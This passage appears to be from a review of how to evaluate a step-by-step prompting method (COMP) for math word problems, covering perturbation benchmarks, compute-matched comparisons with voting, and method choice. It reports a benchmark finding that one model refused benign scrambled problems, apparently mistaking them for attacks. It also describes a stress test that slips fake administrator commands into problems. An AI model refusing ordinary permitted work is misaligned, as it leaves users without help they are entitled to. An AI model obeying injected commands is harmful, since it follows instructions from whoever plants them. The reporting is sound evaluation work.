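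The discarded clauses show why. In one, from a basketball problem, three of Qasim's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A sensible person might well subtract three points, so a benchmark whose expected answer ignores the correction would penalise a reasonable reading. A clause that passed described a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, for a buyer who needed fewer.

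The result rests on 117 problems, too few to rule out a drop of a few points. Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses when it did the labelling and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the two models often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant, although the drop disappeared under either set of labels. Using a language model as the judge is also somewhat circular, since the clauses it finds ambiguous may be the ones that confuse language models generally. GSM-Plus avoided this by using human judges, and on its distractors GPT-4 lost only about 2.5 points from its seed score, while GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 11. Together these results suggest that a clearly irrelevant fact now lowers a strong model's accuracy only slightly.

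New names and numbers do little either. With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points on GSM-Symbolic in the study by Kutakh.

### Changes that break the method

Strong models still lose accuracy when a change makes the usual method wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style questions, and made a simple variation of each that the original method still solves and a hard variation that it doesn't. On the hard set, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.49 percentage points (46 problems) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9 (36 problems). Both are early reasoning models, and newer ones have overtaken them.

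Part of that loss is to be expected, because a problem that needs a new method may be harder. But the researchers also found models applying a familiar technique without checking whether it still fitted, and this got worse when the prompt included the original problem as a worked example. Any prompt with worked examples, including COMP's, could carry this risk. COMP's example about James's CDs is unlikely to resemble the problem at hand closely enough to mislead the model, but a user who picks examples for their similarity could cause this error.

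Rewording is a milder test, and the results are mixed. On GSM-Plus it had almost no effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 74.2% on the reworded questions and 73.6% on the originals, and LLaMA-2-13B did two points better on the reworded ones. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models on high-school problems reworded in the ways that different teachers might. The smaller models' scores fell by 9% to 11%, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were fairly stable. These problems were harder than GSM8K's, which may partly explain the difference between the two studies. The style of the rewording may also matter, because GPT-4 wrote the GSM-Plus versions, and its prose may be easier for a model to follow than that of a teacher writing in a hurry.

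### Missing facts and impossible ones

The study closest to an updated GSM-Plus is *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026). It started from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic and generated 4,473 altered versions in seven families, with up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the candidates, for instance because the rewording had changed the meaning.

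The table gives the results for three of the families. Each score is a percentage of correct answers, weighted so that heavily altered problems count for more.

| Problems | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

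Irrelevant sentences hurt only GPT-4o mini. Conflicting instructions, such as a hint to use the wrong operation or a command presented as coming from an administrator, hurt every model. They are added to the problem without changing it, and GSM-Plus doesn't test them.

Another family of changes made the questions unanswerable in five ways. A second model, GPT-4o mini, judged how clearly each response recognised the flaw, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.92 to 0.95 on missing information and 0.78 to 0.90 on fabricated evidence. They did less well on values that nobody could know yet (0.36 to 0.74) and on invented entities (0.33 to 0.67).

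On impossible premises, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored 0.07 to 0.08, because they carried out the arithmetic and returned a number. An example would be a version of Janet's problem in which she bakes with 20 of her 16 eggs. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model on ordinary problems, scored 0.47, and it isn't clear why. Each type had fewer than 80 questions on average, and Golsefid warns that the judge may be biased, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the contrast.

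COMP's largest gain came from noticing missing information, which GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, already did more than 90% of the time in a single response. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 47.3% on GSM-Plus and GPT-4 scored 67.5%. The two scoring methods differ, so the improvement over the older models can't be measured exactly, but COMP has little left to gain there with a newer model.

Impossible premises are a better target for an extra check, but nobody has tested COMP on them. Its instruction about "None" might cover them if the model treated an impossible situation as having "no valid answer". Reviewing each step might not help, since 16 − 3 − 20 = −7 is correct arithmetic. Asking a specific question, such as whether a negative number of eggs makes sense, seems more promising. Existing benchmarks can also reward the wrong behaviour. In GSM-Hard, for example, the reference answer for Janet's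 income is negative.

### Scrambled text

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) scrambles how a problem is presented without changing its content. It applies 13 reversible transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Some reverse the word order, others mix two problems together, and others write the text along a zigzag path through a grid. The prompt includes instructions for undoing the transformation, so a person with pen and paper could recover the problem exactly.

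Scrambling the prompts lowered accuracy by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and by 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts, which the researchers think its safety filters mistook for attacks. Two open-weight reasoning models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by 53% and 47%. Accuracy also depended on the layout in odd ways. On the 2024 problems, Gemini solved 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

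One of the paper's side experiments is more relevant to COMP than this test, because few users will send a school problem written in a zigzag. The researchers gave models several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. In the models whose attention the researchers measured, the middle and late layers still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and their solutions. The researchers suggest that models should periodically clear their working and continue from a summary.

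COMP already does a little of this, because each call carries over only the accepted steps. But solutions to school problems are so short that there may be nothing worth clearing. Clearing might matter more for long problems, where nobody has tried COMP.

### Counting what broke and what was fixed

Total scores aren't enough to tell whether a method helps, because the same net gain can come from very different changes. COMP solved 16 more problems with missing information than chain-of-thought did. The paper's scores are compatible with COMP solving 20 problems that chain-of-thought missed and missing 4 that it solved, or with COMP solving 40 and missing 24. A difference that large would arise by chance in about 0.2% of tests in the first case and about 6% in the second.

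A test of COMP, or of any other prompting method, against chain-of-thought on altered problems could go like this:

1. Write the two prompts so that they differ only in the method. If one includes a line about "None" or irrelevant facts, the other should too.
2. Draw seed questions at random and include all eight altered versions of each. GSM-Plus has a ready-made smaller set called testmini. Its description gives 200 seed questions and 2,400 altered versions, which doesn't add up at eight versions each, so count the seeds before computing a drop rate.
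3. Run both methods on every problem and save each answer.
4. For each kind of change, count the problems that only the new method solved (fixed) and those that only chain-of-thought solved (broken). Problems with the same result under both methods don't affect the comparison.
5. Work out how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as fixed against broken. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.
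6. For all the kinds together, compare whole seeds. The eight versions of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as 960 separate problems exaggerates the evidence. Instead, take the difference in the number of versions solved for each seed, flip the signs of these differences at random several thousand times, and see how often the total comes out as large as the real one.
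7. Run chain-of-thought against itself, with a small change in the wording of its prompt. Whatever breaks and gets fixed in that comparison is the noise that the new method has to exceed.
8. Read the problems on which the methods disagree, without knowing which method gave which answer, and remove those with a wrong or ambiguous answer key.
9. Report missing information separately, along with the number of solvable problems that each method answered with "None".

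We can conclude that a method makes the model more robust only if its net gain per hundred problems is larger on the altered problems than on the seeds. COMP's net gain was 2.5 on the seeds and 1.1 on the altered problems that had an answer.

The test also needs to be large. If exactly one of two methods is right on 15% of problems, and it is the new method in 60% of those cases, the new method has a net gain of three points. Detecting that gain with 80% probability takes about 195 such cases, or about 1,300 problems in total, which is nearly the whole GSM8K test set for each kind of change. With 120 problems per kind, only a gain about as large as COMP's on missing information has a good chance of being detected.

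## Deciding whether the extra calls are worth making

A statistically sound gain does not necessarily justify using COMP. The method makes at least seven calls per problem, so it has to beat self-consistency given the same amount of compute.

### Matching the budget

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, gives an example of how the usual comparison with a single chain of thought misleads. Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, solved 83.3% of 150 GSM8K questions with one chain, generating 295 tokens per question. It solved 86.7% with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of the model answer, read one another's solutions, revise their own over two rounds and then vote, but debate generated 2,681 tokens per question. A majority vote over independent chains solved 89.0% with the same number of tokens as debate.

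Mirzaei's procedure for finding that last figure works for any method that makes extra calls:

1. Run the method on a fixed set of questions. For each question, add up every token the model generates, including critiques, verdicts and discarded drafts.
2. Sample 16 independent chains of thought for each question, and store the answer and length of each.
3. Draw one chain at random from the 16, then two, three, four, six, eight, 12 and all 16. At each size, take the most common answer and add up the lengths. Repeat this 200 times and average the results.
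4. Plot accuracy against tokens, join the points with straight lines, and read off the accuracy at the method's own cost.
5. Compare the two question by question. The method earns its cost only if it lies above the curve by more than chance would explain.

One pool of 16 chains is enough for the whole curve, because drawing three of them at random is equivalent to sampling three new ones. The real curve rises quickly and then flattens, so straight lines between measured points run slightly below it. This gives the method under test a small advantage.

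The number of calls is a poor measure of how much computation a method uses. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a strategy designed to get about 60 solutions out of 15 queries. The strategy beat self-consistency at an equal number of queries but never at an equal number of tokens.

Counting only generated tokens makes methods like COMP look better against voting than they should, because it leaves out the tokens the model has to read. Mirzaei counted both for a method in which a model picks the best of its own eight solutions. With the smallest model on GSM8K, this method trailed voting by 7.7 points when only generated tokens were counted and by 9.1 points when both were, because the model had to reread all eight solutions to choose one. Voting also has a shorter waiting time.

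### COMP against five chains of thought

Li and colleagues included a voting baseline that used five chains of thought per problem. It scored 76.67% on the seed questions and 66.88% on the altered ones. The table compares it with one chain and with COMP, in numbers of problems.

| Method | Calls per problem | Seeds solved, of 120 | Altered problems solved, of 960 | Altered problems with an answer solved, of 840 |
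|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 1 | 89 | 604 | 555 |
| One COMP run | 7 to 25 | 92 | 629 | 564 |
| Vote over five chains | 5 | 92 | 642 | 594 |
| COMP with voting at each step | Not stated | 96 | 681 | 614 |

The last column leaves out problems with missing information, where COMP's instruction to answer "None" probably gave it an advantage. On the other altered problems, voting solved 39 more than a single chain, and COMP solved 9 more. Voting didn't help with missing information (it solved 48 problems, compared with 49 for one chain), as one would expect if the prompt never told the model it could answer "None".

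The calls column overstates how much computation COMP needs, because many of its replies are very short. Li and colleagues don't report token counts, but their printed solutions allow a rough estimate for the altered problem about Anne's sweets. The chain-of-thought answer is about 200 tokens long. COMP's premises, five steps and completion checks come to perhaps 500 tokens if every review replies "Pass" and every draft stops after one step. If each draft continued to the end of the solution, the total would be nearer 1,000. COMP therefore generates about as much text as two and a half to five chains of thought.

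At five chains, COMP is behind voting by 13 altered problems, or by 30 without the missing-information problems. At two and a half chains, linear interpolation between the voting scores for one and five chains gives about 618 altered problems, which would put COMP 11 ahead. Without the missing-information problems, it gives about 570, which would put COMP six behind. COMP is therefore ahead on altered problems only when compared with voting at two and a half chains, and only if the score includes the missing-information problems, where the prompts probably differed. The other differences are too small to settle with 120 seeds.

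The comparison looks worse for COMP if the tokens the model reads are counted too. Because each call resends so much text, the model would read about 7,000 tokens for Anne's problem, while five chains need fewer than 1,000. At the 2023 price that Wang and colleagues quote for GPT-3.5, which was the same for reading and writing, COMP would have cost several times as much as the vote. The difference would be smaller with a provider that charges less for repeated text.

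### Voting on each step

Li and colleagues also combined the two methods. Their program samples several versions of each step and keeps the one whose subgoal and calculation occur most often before moving on to the next. A mistake that appears in only one or two samples never enters the record, whereas in ordinary voting a mistake stays in its chain to the end.

The drawback is that samples can split the vote by starting with different correct steps. In Janet's problem, one sample might start with 16 − 3 = 13, another with 3 + 4 = 7 and a third with 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, all of which lead to $18. The program also has to recognise "eggs left to sell" and "remaining eggs" as the same subgoal. Li and colleagues describe the method in one sentence, which doesn't give the number of samples or the rule for matching subgoals.

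COMP with voting scored 80.00% on the seeds and, according to the paper, 69.47% on the altered problems. But the paper's appendix lists scores for each of the eight kinds of change, and these average 70.94%, or 681 problems, while 69.47% is about 667. The paper's shorter table has separate scores for number changes, operation changes and missing information, which match the appendix apart from rounding. The error must therefore be in the overall score or in the score for rewording or distractors.

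The discrepancy changes which method looks more robust. COMP with voting has a drop rate of 13.2% with the printed score and 11.3% with the recalculated one, compared with 12.8% for voting over five chains. When problems with missing information are excluded, leaving only altered problems that have an answer, voting over five chains has the lower drop rate, at 7.8% compared with 8.6% for COMP with voting.

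By the category scores, COMP with voting solved 39 more altered problems than five chains did. Missing information accounts for 19 of these, distractors for 11 and reversed operations for 7. COMP with voting solved five fewer problems with substituted numbers and three fewer reworded ones. A single COMP run showed no gain on distractors, and Li and colleagues attribute the gain with voting to repeated attempts.

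But the comparison doesn't give both methods the same number of calls. If the program drew five drafts for each step and left the other calls unchanged, Anne's problem would take 36 calls instead of 16. With five samples of every call, it would take 80. Five chains of thought are too few for a fair comparison with either. A vote over 15 or 20 chains would be fairer, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

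### Planning prompts at equal cost

Wang and colleagues ran the first broad comparison at equal budgets, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models. They included plan-and-solve and least-to-most prompting, which set subgoals as COMP does. Both are easy to combine with voting because each solution ends in an answer that a program can count. They therefore sampled solutions from each prompt repeatedly and plotted accuracy against total tokens.

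On GPT-3.5, plain chain-of-thought with voting did best in most cases across five datasets, including GSM8K and the harder MATH. The exception was HotpotQA, whose questions require linking facts from several texts. There, plan-and-solve with voting did better. With other models, another prompt sometimes ended up scoring higher than chain-of-thought. The researchers concluded that the published gains for these methods came mainly from larger budgets.

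This is weak evidence for any single comparison, because Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset and didn't report confidence intervals. The models are also old now. An average over many plots can still be informative, but the researchers could easily have missed a gain of three or four points from a planning prompt.

Their explanation of why voting works is useful for judging other methods. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and that each chain is right with probability p. The chance that at least three of five chains are right is

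10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a single chain is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote among five independent chains is right 68% of the time, but at 0.4 the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single chain. With more votes, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero. A word problem has many possible wrong answers, so the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Given enough chains, voting solves exactly the questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

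A better prompt could raise that ceiling. If stating subgoals made the right answer the most common one on questions where it had been second, COMP would improve accuracy in a way that sampling more ordinary chains could not. This is the best theoretical case for combining COMP with voting, and testing it requires a curve long enough to show where ordinary voting levels off.

### Thirty-six comparisons

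Mirzaei repeated the test with proper statistics on smaller models. The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. It covers seven methods:

- One chain of thought, with greedy decoding.
- Plan-and-solve, also with greedy decoding.
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and rewriting.
- Reflexion, in which the model judges whether its answer is correct and, if not, writes down what may have gone wrong and tries again.
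- A forced version of Reflexion, which skips the judgement and always makes three further attempts.
- Best-of-N, in which the model samples eight solutions and then picks the one it considers most likely to be correct.
- Multi-agent debate.

Mirzaei ran all seven methods on the two smaller models and four of them on the largest, for 36 comparisons in total. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of voting at the same cost, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark.

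| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
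| Best-of-N | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |

No method was reliably better than voting, and ten results were reliably worse. Only two of the ten remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. With 150 questions, the study could usually detect differences of five or six points, so it could have missed a real advantage of two points.

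The three methods that always inspect or rewrite their own output (Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-N) did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons. Mirzaei chose this grouping after correcting a scoring error, so it was not a test planned in advance. The 18 results also overlap, since methods tested on the same model and benchmark share their questions and their voting baseline. Still, losing all 18 comparisons would be unlikely if self-inspection were as good a use of tokens as another attempt.

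The plan-and-solve results are the most relevant to subgoals. The method's one large gain, on MATH-500 with the 3B model, seems to come from greedy decoding, because a single greedy chain of thought did even better there. Compared with greedy chain of thought, plan-and-solve was 0.6 to 3.3 points less accurate across both benchmarks and both models, and its output was slightly longer. These differences are within the noise, but there is no sign that telling a small model to plan first helps.

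The conclusion that nothing beat voting depends slightly on which questions are included. A limit of 1,024 tokens per reply cut off some long solutions to MATH-500 problems. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method had answered, plan-and-solve beat voting by 8.5 points with the 3B model, and Best-of-N beat it by 2.7 points with the 7B model, both significantly. That subset leaves out the longest problems, so neither analysis is clearly right. GSM8K answers were short enough to avoid the cutoff.

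### Counting answers or judging them

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because a program can also choose by counting the answers in the same eight solutions, so only the selection method differs.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
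| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The gap nearly disappears with the 7B model, mainly because its pick matched the most common answer more often. On GSM8K the two differed on 30 questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. Where exactly one of them was right, the model's pick was right in only 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of cases, which suggests that even the larger models are poor at choosing between answers. The counts at 7B are very small, and Mirzaei couldn't run anything larger, so a much stronger model might choose better than the vote.

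Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4, which classified 99.2% of its correct GSM8K answers as correct but only 15.6% of its incorrect ones as incorrect. A method that uses this kind of check to decide when to try again will rarely retry the problems it got wrong.

Reflexion's check on its own answers can fail completely. The 1.5B model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected or tried again, and the method amounted to an ordinary chain of thought followed by a short verdict. It scored well in the table because it used little compute, but a reader who saw only the final accuracy would have credited the score to reflection. With the 3B model, Reflexion stopped after the first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions.

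In COMP's review, the model rewrites a step only if it strongly believes that the step is wrong. If it always replied "Pass", COMP would be a chain of thought written one step at a time, with a list of premises. Li and colleagues don't report how often the review changed a step or how often the completion check stopped the loop too early. Anyone who builds such a loop should log both, along with how often a change made a right answer wrong.

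Neither Mirzaei nor Wang and colleagues tested COMP. Its more cautious review might do less harm than Self-Refine, which rewrites a whole solution whether or not it was wrong, but it might also help less. Methods that share COMP's main ingredients (setting subgoals and self-checking) did not reliably beat voting with equal compute on these models, so a claim that COMP does better now needs direct evidence.

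### Step-by-step prompts for current models

The arguments so far concern conventional models, but reasoning models already do some of COMP's work before they answer. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek rewarded its R1 models during training for putting their reasoning in a marked section of the response. In the planted-error test by Silver and colleagues, R1 usually recovered from a faulty line without a review prompt, though the test is weaker evidence about whether reasoning models choose good subgoals.

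Telling a reasoning model to think step by step does little for its accuracy. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested "Think step by step" on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, with 25 attempts at each. Average scores rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer.

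Conventional models gained more, up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only compared with a prompt that told them to answer directly. Many of them reasoned step by step when the prompt said nothing about it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made some models less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, answered fewer questions correctly on all 25 attempts. The questions were much harder than school arithmetic and needed specialist knowledge, and all of these models have since been superseded, so the exact gains don't apply to school arithmetic on current models. Many current models probably still reason step by step without being told to.

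In *GSM-Plus-BN*, a study closer to the subject of COMP, Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) translated GSM-Plus into Bengali. They tested six open-weight models on 1,000 seed questions and 8,000 altered versions, using both a plain prompt and a step-by-step reasoning prompt. The scores below for altered versions are averages over the eight kinds of change.

| Model | Seeds, plain | Seeds, step by step | Altered, plain | Altered, step by step |
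|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 14.0% | 76.3% | 31.4% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.2% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.9% | 90.3% | 73.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95.7% | 90.6% | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.1% | 87.8% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.0% | 92.7% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

In Paul and colleagues' figures, step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of four of the six models on the seed questions, although they write that it improved most models. On the altered problems, Qwen3-32B gained about 24 points, the two larger Llama models gained 2.5 to 4, and the rest changed by less than two.

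Some of the seed scores look wrong. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-32B solved 14.0% of the seed questions but 47.5% of the reworded versions, which ask the same thing. Weak arithmetic would affect both. It seems more likely that the scoring program couldn't read the format of the model's answers to the seed questions, though Paul and colleagues don't investigate this. Qwen3-32B's large gain may therefore come partly from giving answers in a format the program could read.

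No model exceeded 33% on missing information with either prompt, which fits the earlier suspicion about COMP's line on "None". The printed step-by-step prompt only instructs the model to produce a solution and gives no way to reply that the problem has no solution.

### Extra budget for a reasoning model

With a reasoning model, the budget can also go into a longer single response. Iacobacci and colleagues compared the options on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter model derived from R1, giving each method the same number of thinking tokens. They used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. At 24,000 tokens, these are the numbers solved out of 90 attempts, 30 for each model:

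| Use of the budget | Problems solved, of 90 |
|---|---|
| One long response | 50 |
| Three responses and a vote | 50 |
| One answer, then feedback and a revision | 48 |
| Three responses and a call that merges them into one answer | 57 |

Merging did best, although most of its lead came from Qwen3-8B. This seems to contradict Mirzaei, whose models did worse when they chose among their own solutions. The difference could come from the models' training in reasoning, from the harder problems or from chance, since seven problems out of 90 is a small lead. The researchers' program also had some trouble extracting answers for the vote. These results don't show that reflection works better than voting or a longer response, and the researchers didn't test a loop of subgoals.

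The extra calls may not be worth making for school arithmetic. In the study by Kutakh, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed only 21 of the 1,000 original problems with a single chain of thought. Running COMP on all of them would take at least 7,000 calls to correct at most those 21 answers, some of which may be marked wrong only because of errors in the answer key. A user would do better to rerun the few problems on which two independent responses disagree.

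### Choosing a method

Accuracy aside, splitting a solution into calls lets the program act between steps. It can run a calculation in Python, reject a negative number of eggs, or wait for a teacher to approve the subgoal before the model continues. With a single response, the program can't do any of this until the response is finished. Some developers of reasoning models don't publish the reasoning, so users can't inspect it even then.

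If someone only needs to read the steps afterwards, one call is enough. The prompt can request a list of premises with units, a named subgoal before each calculation, a check that the last quantity is the one the question asked for, and "None" if a fact is missing. This keeps most of COMP's instructions but drops the repeated reading. It still needs testing against a plain prompt, because extra instructions can make answers worse. A solution written on request may also differ from the reasoning the model used to reach its answer, so a reader should check the steps and not treat them as a record of that reasoning.

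The table below assumes school-level problems. In the table, a small model is one that often makes mistakes on these problems, and a strong conventional model is one that rarely does.

| Model | Who needs the steps? | Tools | Budget per problem | Method to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Nobody | None | One call | The problem alone, with a line about missing information |
| Reasoning model | Nobody | None | Several calls | A second response, and more only if the first two disagree |
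| Reasoning model | A reader, afterwards | Python | One call, plus running the code | A visible answer with premises, subgoals and code for the calculations |
| Strong conventional model | Nobody | None | One call | Chain-of-thought |
| Strong conventional model | Nobody | Python | One or two calls | Chain-of-thought, with code for long or awkward numbers |
| Small model | Nobody | None | Several calls | A vote over independent chains of thought |
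| Small model that writes code well | Nobody | Python | Several calls | A vote over independent programs |
| Any model | A person or program that must approve each step | Python if possible | Many calls | A subgoal loop with a cap on steps and a log of what each check changed |
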